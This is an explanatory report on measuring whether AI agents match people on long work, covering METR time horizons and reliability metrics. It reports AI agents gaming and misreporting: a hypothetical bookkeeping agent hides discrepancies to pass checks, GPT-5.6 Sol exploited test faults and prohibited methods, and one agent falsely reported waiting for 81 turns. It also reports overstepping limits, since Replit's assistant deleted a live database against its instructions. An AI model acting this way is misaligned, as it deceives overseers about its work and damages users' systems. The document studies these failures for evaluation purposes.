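# Comparing AI agents with people on long real-world work: reliability, generalisation and goal-directedness

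## What it means for an agent to work as well as a person over time

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to work towards an assigned goal over repeated steps, without a person directing each one. For example, a chatbot can explain to a shop owner how to pay a supplier, while an agent can open the accounting software, find the invoice, check it against the order and send the money. Companies already use agents for programming, research and customer service. As agents take on more of a job, it is natural to compare them with the people who would otherwise do it. This comparison is hard to make, mostly because "works as well as a person over time" combines several different properties.

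The definition also matters outside the laboratory, because some bills and company policies, including the US Senate bill S. 2938, attach duties to systems that can work alone for long periods about as well as a person. Large AI developers also publish safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes these as if-then commitments, in which the developer takes specified safety or security measures when a system reaches a predefined threshold. Someone then has to judge whether a particular agent has reached that threshold.

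### Agents, scaffolds and runs

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. A system could meet one definition without meeting the other, because OpenAI's concerns results and Anthropic's concerns control. Lassiter and Bent prefer to grade systems along five dimensions, and they separate goal-directed behaviour from coherence over time. That distinction seems right here, since a system may pursue an objective competently for an hour and contradict its own records a week later.

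A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and runs its loop of actions. It shows the model the current state of the ledger, carries out whatever action the model selects, feeds back the result and repeats. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the scaffold together. In an account of agents that wrote software for several hours at a stretch, engineers at Anthropic reported that the design of the scaffold had a substantial impact on how well the agents did. So nobody can say how good a bookkeeper a model is without specifying the scaffold.

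For the same reason, a model's answers to questions are weak evidence of what an agent will do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) concludes that inferring an agent's behaviour from the underlying model's responses requires a strong and unsubstantiated assumption. Part of the problem is that a model inside a scaffold receives far longer and more complex inputs than a questionnaire supplies. A model may correctly answer that a bookkeeper should never alter a month's accounts after closing them, but an agent built on that model may still alter them.

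A task is a single piece of work with defined inputs and a test for success, and a run is one attempt by an agent at a task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with scoring rules, which lets testers compare systems. Because a model's output varies between runs, testers usually run each task several times. They also need to check the outcome of each run, which Anthropic distinguishes from the transcript. A flight-booking agent may say at the end of the transcript that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, a bookkeeping agent may report that the accounts balance when the ledger shows that they don't.

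### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a system can do when it tries, and a propensity is what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about gender or age. It produces the best rota when those factors are absent but a worse one when they are present, and more skill at scheduling would not fix this.

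More of a capability is never worse, but either too little or too much of a propensity can cause failure. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore model the chance of success as a hill-shaped curve, the product of one curve that rises past a lower limit and another that falls past an upper limit. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless system picks the 1% chance and a timid one picks the certain $10. Only a system with a moderate aversion to risk picks the 50% chance, which has the highest average payoff. In their experiments, propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and capabilities and propensities together predicted it better than either alone. The experiments used easy multiple-choice questions and models deliberately pushed towards one tendency or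 the other. These conditions are quite unlike a year of office work, though the principle carries over well enough.

Employers are familiar with the distinction between capability and propensity. A bookkeeper may be capable of reconciling a bank account, but whether they do it every month with nobody checking is a question of propensity, and the answer may depend on circumstances that no test reproduced. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the less an organisation knows about the conditions an agent will meet, the more its evaluation has to rely on capability. According to the law firm BCLP, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists "lack of performance reliability" among a model's propensities, alongside misalignment with human intent.

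### A bookkeeper's year

Suppose a small company has an agent keep its books for a year. The agent records and classifies transactions, matches invoices to orders, applies sales tax, reconciles the bank account and closes the books each month. A competent human bookkeeper would make some mistakes, but would notice when the tax rate changed and would still be following the owner's January instructions in November. Three imaginary agents fall short of this in different ways.

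The erratic agent can carry out every procedure, but it is unreliable because it makes random mistakes. It posts an invoice twice in March, handles an identical one properly in April and misreads a date in May. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *New Paper* that when people call a coworker reliable, they ordinarily mean more than that the coworker gets things right most of the time. People also expect a reliable coworker to produce the same result on the same job, give some warning when unsure and make mistakes that others can repair.

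The narrow agent makes no mistakes with the rules and software that its developers used in training and testing. When the sales-tax rate changes on 1 July, it keeps applying the old rate to every sale. A new version of the accounting software might cause similar mistakes. The agent's performance does not generalise, meaning it does not carry over to conditions outside the tests.

The straying agent can do every step, under old rules and new ones, but it is not steadily goal-directed. Some months it stops when the bank account nearly reconciles, moves the unexplained remainder into a miscellaneous account and reports the month closed. By autumn it is working to make the month-end checks pass, whether or not the books are right. Something like this can happen when an agent compresses its memory to save space, as agents on long jobs often do. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on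 such agents, notes that when a compression method is tuned to keep what the task needs, nothing in the tuning makes it keep a limit that never comes up until the agent breaks it. An instruction from January never to pay a new supplier without approval could be lost this way.

All three agents could get about 90 tasks right on a benchmark of 100 short bookkeeping tasks, each about fifteen minutes' work for a person. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every task. The narrow agent fails the ten tasks that involve an unfamiliar tax rule, and the straying agent gives up on the ten that require a patient search for a small discrepancy.

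The differences between the agents would show over a year in the job. Suppose each has 20 tasks a month. The erratic agent makes about two mistakes a month, which could be in any of the tasks, and has only a 12% chance of a month without any (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times). The narrow agent makes no mistakes until the end of June, then ten a month if the new tax rate affects half the work. The straying agent may show no visible problem until an auditor opens the miscellaneous account. The narrow agent's score of 90 also depended partly on the test writer's choice of tasks. It would have scored 100 if no tasks had involved unfamiliar tax rules, and 50 if fifty had.

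Different models sometimes have the same average score. In *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), by the accounting software seller DualEntry, three leading models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each scored 81.2% on 101 tasks. Each model therefore passed 82 tasks, but the score doesn't show whether all three failed the same 19. In *RiskReason* (2026), a benchmark of financial risk reasoning, Phi-4 and DeepSeek had the same overall accuracy but differed considerably on tasks with many dependent steps. In a typical failure, the model began with a correct calculation but did not carry the updated balance forward.

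Even a single agent's final score does not show why it failed. *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) gives the example of an agent reconciling a 20,000-line export of invoices. If the ledger comes out wrong, the agent may have fetched the wrong terms, miscalculated an adjustment, or dropped one invoice and so shifted every later entry onto the wrong record. To separate such causes, the study tested seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on simple operations repeated line by line through documents of growing length. The best, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 91% of items correct on the shortest documents to 55% on the longest. That 55% average hid large differences between operations, as the model got 96% of the arithmetic right but only 26% of the table rearrangements. The models ran with step-by-step reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and the leading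 closed models were not tested, so these figures do not show how well the best agents now available would do.

Telling the three bookkeepers apart takes different tests. Repeating the same tasks identifies the erratic agent, because it fails different ones each time. The narrow agent fails the same ten tasks on every repeat, and a tester has to vary the rules and the software to find out why. The straying agent might also fail the same ten, so the tester has to read the transcripts or let it work long enough for its habits to show.

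### Three meanings of "long"

A phrase such as "works alone for long periods" can refer to the length of the task, the length of the run or the length of service. People easily confuse the three, but an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

METR, a research group that tests AI agents, measures a task's difficulty by its length, meaning the time a skilled person would need to do it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading this as the time an agent can act by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a "two-hour task" may take an agent a fraction of that time. Volume doesn't make a task long in METR's sense either. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could share them out. By that standard, classifying a year's worth of receipts is many short tasks,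 while tracing one discrepancy back through six months of entries, where each correction exposes another error, is a single long task. Volume can still cause problems if an agent works through everything in a single pass, so Willette and colleagues advise splitting such work into small numbered pieces.

Run length is how long the agent itself keeps going, and there are several ways to count it: actions, clock time, or the amount of text the model processes. None of them is a measure of achievement. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguish the length a task requires from the length a run turns out to have, since repeated failures can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty. They describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner",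 sent the question to somebody else and then, for 81 turns, reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and delivered nothing. (It is also hard to say which of the three bookkeepers this agent most resembles, and real failures are often like that.)

Length of service is how long the agent stays in the job, perhaps over thousands of separate runs. This is the sense employers care about, and the one benchmarks test least often. For example, more than 40 accounting professionals, with a median of 11 years' experience, wrote and solved the tasks in an accounting benchmark from the company Mercor (Mercor, 2026). Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that the best agent scored 71.5%. But each of the benchmark's ten fictional companies is set at a single month-end, so an agent never has to work from books it closed the month before.

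AccountingBench, from the New York research team Penrose Labs, comes closer because it covers a full year of a real software company's finances. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* reports that after the first month, the strongest models of the time typically had balances within 1% of human accountants'. Penrose qualified that result for the months that followed.

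A year of work is likely to be harder for an agent than twelve separate months, because early mistakes can carry forward. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how a small early mistake stays in an agent's working material and later steps reuse it as if it were correct, so the result is internally consistent but wrong. For example, an agent that files a supplier under the wrong heading in January may follow that precedent in February. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, using an AI model to read and label each run. The typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. Most of the 95 runs lasted a few dozen steps or fewer, so extending the finding to a year of work is an inference.

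An agent can do a job for a long time without running continuously, however. A company could start the agent afresh each morning and have a person compare its work with the bank statement every month, which would give many errors little time to spread. But tax rules and software would still change during the year, and the supplier may replace the model inside the agent, so the system at work in December may differ from the one the company tested in January. Rabanser and colleagues therefore want testing to continue as models and environments change. Anthropic similarly recommends that once an agent already in use comfortably passes a set of tasks, developers keep running those tasks to learn whether it can still do them reliably.

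## Measuring task length: the time horizon

The time horizon is the one widely used measure of task length. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* to express what AI models can do in terms of what people can do. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The measure is appealing because most people have some idea of what a programmer can do in two hours, whereas a score of 81.2% on an accounting benchmark means little to anyone who hasn't seen the questions. It also allows a model that manages ten-second tasks to be put on the same chart as one that manages ten-hour tasks.

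### How METR calculates a horizon

METR uses a collection of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task's length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

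Next, METR tries the model in different scaffolds on a small separate set of tasks and chooses one scaffold. It then runs the resulting agent six times on each task in the main collection, with a limit on each run's time and on how much text the model can process. Software and human reviewers then look for runs in which the agent passed the check without doing the work, and METR rescores those runs.

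Agents usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. If t is the time a task takes a person, the agent's predicted chance of success is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from ten to twenty. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × 2^(−1.386/β), where 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4 because an 80% chance means odds of four to one. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that a dozen variants of one puzzle don't dominate the result.

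Suppose an imaginary agent attempts four tasks, six times each:

| Time the task takes a person | Successful runs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 of 6 | 84% |
| 1 hour | 4 of 6 | 64% |
| 4 hours | 2 of 6 | 36% |
| 16 hours | 1 of 6 | 16% |

The curve that makes these results most likely has β = 0.56 and h = 2 hours. So the agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, although it never attempted a two-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 2 hours × 2^(−1.386/0.56), or about 22 minutes.

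Suppose the agent passes the 16-hour task three times instead of once, and all its other results stay the same. The best-fitting curve becomes flatter. The agent's 50% horizon rises to about 4.9 hours, but its 80% horizon falls to about 11 minutes, even though it did no worse on any task. METR (2026) acknowledged this weakness in a January note on the method's limitations. A curve with only two parameters can't fit the easy and hard ends separately, so better performance on tasks an agent rarely completes can lower its 80% horizon. METR would prefer a more flexible curve, and it originally included the 80% figure mainly as a check on the 50% one.

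The logistic curve also doesn't explain why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a set of mathematical problems and compared the logistic curve with one on which success decays exponentially with human time, as it would if every extra minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake. The two curves gave similar model rankings and horizons of a similar order of magnitude, but their 80% horizons can differ considerably. Exponential decay always puts the 80% horizon at 32% of the 50% horizon, which would be 39 minutes for an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon, compared with 22 minutes in the table's example. The paper recommends reading horizons as summaries of a particular benchmark, which depend on its tasks and human timings.

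### What a two-hour task is

The time horizon measures how much connected work an agent can do, because METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as one long task. A bookkeeper, for example, may work a 40-hour week without doing any task longer than an hour.

Task length is also based on how long the work would take someone new to the project. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelance contractors, who don't know the history of the code or what colleagues agreed last month. An established bookkeeper might explain a discrepancy in ten minutes because they know that one supplier always invoices twice, while a temporary replacement might take two hours. METR's scale would count this as a two-hour task. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, Naam reports estimates of this gap as high as tenfold. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may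 therefore be able to do much less than an experienced employee does in a day.

An agent with a two-hour horizon can also have much more or less than an even chance of completing a particular two-hour task. METR looked at how GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, performed on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

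Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar pattern across 26 models. All of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if each run were an independent draw at the success rate on the fitted curve. So the outcome depends much more on the particular task than on luck. An employer who learns which tasks an agent can do may therefore get a success rate far above 50%, but running the agent again on a task it has failed will often not help.

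### How agents outgrew the tasks

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR brackets a model's ability between easy tasks that it can do and hard tasks that it can't. METR needs both kinds of task to measure a time horizon. If a model passes nearly every task, METR can tell that its horizon is long but not how long.

METR's first collection had 170 tasks, of which 14 would take a person eight hours or more. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily pass without doing the work. The new collection has 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person at least eight hours. The larger collection reduced the uncertainty for strong models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the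 estimate. (METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly redrawing tasks and runs at random from its results and refitting the curve.) But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, and used estimates for the rest.

The new tasks also changed the results for models METR had already measured. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Horizons mostly rose for recent models and fell for older ones, so the trend became steeper. The horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. For the whole period since 2019 it stayed at about 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. If so, the choice of tasks explains part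 of the apparent acceleration.

Models soon reached the limits of this collection too. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That range runs from a long morning's work for a person to more than a week and a half of full-time work. Lee reports that David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

Because the best models failed so few tasks, choices about the analysis mattered more. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR added that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. The logistic curve is very sensitive to results on the easiest tasks, where a few failures tend to flatten it.

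The same note is relevant to Witkin's objection, in *Against the METR graph*, that models may have seen the answers during training. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the set that supplied most of METR's original collection, have public solutions. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR made about 15% of the tasks public. When it left these out, most models' 50% horizons hardly changed. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, although METR thought the high scores behind the drop were probably legitimate. This is fairly good evidence that memorisation isn't the main explanation for the trend, but weaker evidence about any one model. It also can't rule out that solutions to the private tasks exist elsewhere.

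On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of around 16 hours, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected to the idea that the model had "broken" the chart. In Marcus's view the tasks were too easy only for measuring 50% success, and there was still plenty of room to measure 80% or 95%. Naam puts the same model's 80% horizon at four hours, well inside the range of METR's tasks. This is a fair point, but the 80% figure comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% figure, so a shortage of very hard tasks can distort it as well. (METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks.)

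### When an agent breaks the rules

A more basic problem arose in June 2026, when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs the agent exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited. METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. The horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
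|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving the runs out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models.

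How to score the runs in which an agent cheated depends on whether the question is about capability or propensity. An employer wants work done within the rules, so it makes sense to count them as failures. A bookkeeper who hides an unexplained remainder to pass the month-end check, for example, has not closed the month. But a regulator who wants to know the most that a model could do can't treat 11.3 hours as an upper limit, because a model that takes a prohibited shortcut may also be able to do the task properly. Counting the runs as successes doesn't solve this, because it credits the agent with work it never did. A tester would have to get the agent to attempt the same tasks without breaking the rules. This may be partly possible, as METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often agents cheat.

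### The November 2026 update

METR published its latest figures on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports how well public models do work that could speed up AI research. METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original collection (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR also added more open-ended tasks that require judgement, and models did less well on these.

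*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task that the leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year, for example from 40 hours to 400. The new doubling time, about 110 days, is between the 89 and 131 days that METR had calculated with Time Horizon 1.1 for recent models. The exponential trend has therefore continued on a collection with much longer tasks.

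The longer tasks ease the shortage that made the spring's estimates so uncertain, but it is harder to measure how long people take to do them. Paying several professionals to spend a week or more on the same task is expensive, and some of them will fail. METR already relied on estimates of human time for most tasks of eight hours or more, so the meaning of "a work week" now depends heavily on how accurate those estimates are.

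### Why the trend is firmer than the level

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI, mainly from which models passed it, and compared that difficulty with the time the task takes people.

Difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian used models that didn't assume a straight-line relationship between length and difficulty, these predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than the standard method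 on all twelve of their measures.

This correction mostly affects models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. The different curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each model that is not measured in time. After rescaling, these scores nearly matched METR's published horizons, and did so more closely than the corrected horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how fast AI ability has grown, even if the minutes and hours on its axis are partly wrong.

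Their result is less reassuring about the future. The longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. The rise could flatten again, in which case a model might go from 40 hours to 200 with little real improvement. It could also steepen, and a model improving as fast as before would then appear to stall. The November figures are already above 30 hours.

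The human times are another source of error. Witkin calculates that METR's original collection had about three successful human attempts for each HCAST task, yet METR's method treats their average time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, 29 November 2026) reanalysed the results to include the uncertainty in these times, which made the confidence intervals for the horizons 14% wider. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, since an average of successful attempts leaves out people who would have needed longer than they spent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could become anything from about 17 to 92 hours.

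The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the human times by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. If successive models have horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours, and every human time should be twice as long, the corrected horizons are 2, 4 and 8 hours, each still double the one before. At the current rate of growth, even an error by a factor of 2.3 changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

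An error that grows with task length would affect the trend, though. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, and that we can't tell from the available data whether it did. Suppose measured horizons rose from 1 hour to 16 hours in sixteen months, doubling four times, or once every four months. If the 16-hour tasks would really take an ordinary professional 32 hours, horizons doubled five times, or once every 3.2 months, and METR's method understated the speed of progress.

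The 80% horizons are more doubtful than the 50% ones. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that they are too high by roughly a factor of ten. METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, but tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and the unusually hard ones reduce the horizon more than the unusually easy ones increase it. METR's own alternative curves, however, raised 80% horizons by up to a factor of two. These analyses make different assumptions, and it isn't clear which is closer to the truth, so an 80% horizon could be wrong by more than a factor of two. Moss nevertheless finds that the correction changes forecasts of progress by no more than about a year, because it lowers every model's horizon by a similar proportion.

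Data on work inside AI companies pose a harder challenge to both the level and the trend. Using data published by Google and OpenAI, Naam calculates that their AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Some of this gap is expected, because employees who know a project need less time than the newcomers METR uses for comparison. But even if employees were ten times faster for that reason, a three- or fourfold difference would remain.

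Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. This evidence covers only four months at one company, and real requests are much harder to score than benchmark tasks. But the reanalyses that support the trend all use METR's own tasks, so they can't show whether it holds for real requests.

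## Reliability: success that can be counted on

Two agents can have the same average success but differ in reliability. Suppose that each scores 80% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. The first, like the narrow bookkeeper, always solves the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20. The second, like the erratic bookkeeper, has an 80% chance of solving any given task.

The usual measure of this difference is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task. If an agent has probability p of solving a task, its pass^k on that task is p^k, and its pass^k on a benchmark is the average over all the tasks. People sometimes confuse pass^k with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. With five runs, the two measures rank the agents in opposite orders:

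| | Always solves the same 80 tasks | 80% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| All five runs succeed (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
| At least one of five runs succeeds (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |

Neither agent is always the better choice. An employer who learns which 20 tasks the narrow agent fails can give those to a person and leave the rest unchecked, but would have to check all of the erratic agent's work. Repetition can make an erratic agent more accurate, though. If it answers each yes-or-no question five times and the employer takes the majority answer, that answer will be right about 94% of the time. Repetition wouldn't help the narrow agent, and it doesn't suit actions that are hard to undo, such as paying an invoice.

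Real agents fall somewhere between these two. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites results from τ-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k. GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only 25%. If it had a 61% chance of completing every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. It must therefore have completed some tasks nearly every time, but these made up only about a quarter of the total. METR's results are closer to the narrow agent's, since a model's runs on the same task usually had the same outcome.

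Testers can overestimate pass^k when they have only a few runs. If an agent succeeds in four of six runs, squaring its success rate gives a pass^2 of 44%. But the six runs make 15 pairs, and both runs succeed in only six of those pairs, or 40%. Counting pairs is the better method because squaring an estimated success rate gives too high a figure on average.

### Four dimensions of reliability

pass^k covers only exact repeats of a task. In a real job, people word their requests differently, software breaks down and some mistakes do far more damage than others. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore divide reliability into four dimensions, which they drew from industries such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They propose twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, and designed them to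 be independent of how often the agent succeeds.

Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task under identical conditions. For the main metric, outcome consistency, a tester runs each task K times and calculates p̂, the share of runs that succeed. The task's score is (2p̂ − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if exactly half succeed. Other metrics compare the agent's costs, mix of actions and order of actions between runs.

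The team's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, explains a mistake in the preprint's outcome-consistency metric. The original formula divided the variance of a task's results by the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted this ratio from 1. But it used the sample variance, which multiplies the observed variance by K/(K − 1) to estimate the spread in a larger population. With pass-or-fail results, the observed variance is always p̂(1 − p̂), the largest possible at that success rate. The ratio was therefore above 1 whenever the runs disagreed, and the formula replaced the resulting negative score with 0.

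If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, the observed variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the sample variance is 0.20. The old score was therefore 1 − 0.20/0.16 = −0.25, which was raised to 0. An agent that succeeded in three runs out of five also scored 0, as did every other agent with mixed results. The corrected formula divides the observed variance by 0.25, the largest variance possible on a pass-or-fail task, so the score is now 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36, which equals (2 × 0.8 − 1)². With only five runs, the score still tends to be slightly too high. An agent with a 50% chance on every task should score 0 but would average 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes give the same result by chance.

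Robustness is how well an agent's performance holds up when conditions change. Testers divide the agent's success rate under altered conditions by its normal rate and cap the score at 1. For example, an agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% when users reword their requests has a prompt robustness of 0.75. Rabanser and colleagues calculate similar ratios for faults in the agent's tools and for harmless format changes, such as a database returning its columns in a new order.

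Predictability is whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail. After each task, the agent gives its confidence as a number c between 0 and 1, and the tester compares this with the result y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it failed. The Brier metric, 1 minus the average of (c − y)², combines calibration and discrimination.

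Safety here covers only how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are. The score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, where low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits medium-severity violations in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.98, the same as one that commits high-severity violations in 2% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues average the other three dimensions into an overall score but report safety separately, because an average can hide a rare disaster. As an example of unreliability in practice, they mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this.

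### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, such as changing a booking. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

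Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off random sampling, so that any remaining differences between its attempts came from sources such as rounding errors and server load. They also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each request, injected faults into the tools with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats that the tools used. An AI model judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

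Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The final version of the paper added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, after the team had closed some loopholes through which agents could find GAIA's answers. The new models were all noticeably more accurate, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

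Some dimensions of reliability improved more than others. Most agents handled faulty tools and changed formats well, but some did much worse when a request was reworded. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Recent models also broke fewer rules, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

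An agent can score well on these metrics while failing most of its tasks. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent solved 79% of tasks and the least accurate solved 13%, but both had an outcome consistency of 0.84. With five runs, a single task can score only 1, 0.36 or 0.04, so each agent must have had the same outcome in all five runs on between 75% and 83% of the tasks. The least accurate agent was consistent because it failed so regularly. Overall reliability was also the same, at 0.82, for an agent with an accuracy of 26% and one with an accuracy of 76%. A regulator who required only a minimum reliability score could therefore approve an agent that fails about three tasks in four.

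The most accurate agent's discrimination was 0.57, barely better than the 0.5 that random confidence ratings would give. An employer could not have relied on it to flag its own mistakes.

The overall score rose slowly partly because of how the team calculated it. Most agents were already close to 1 on two of the three robustness metrics, so that part of the score had little room to rise. Consistency and discrimination are better evidence of slow progress, because they started lower and still improved little. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and the newest models they tested are older than GPT-6 and Claude Fable.

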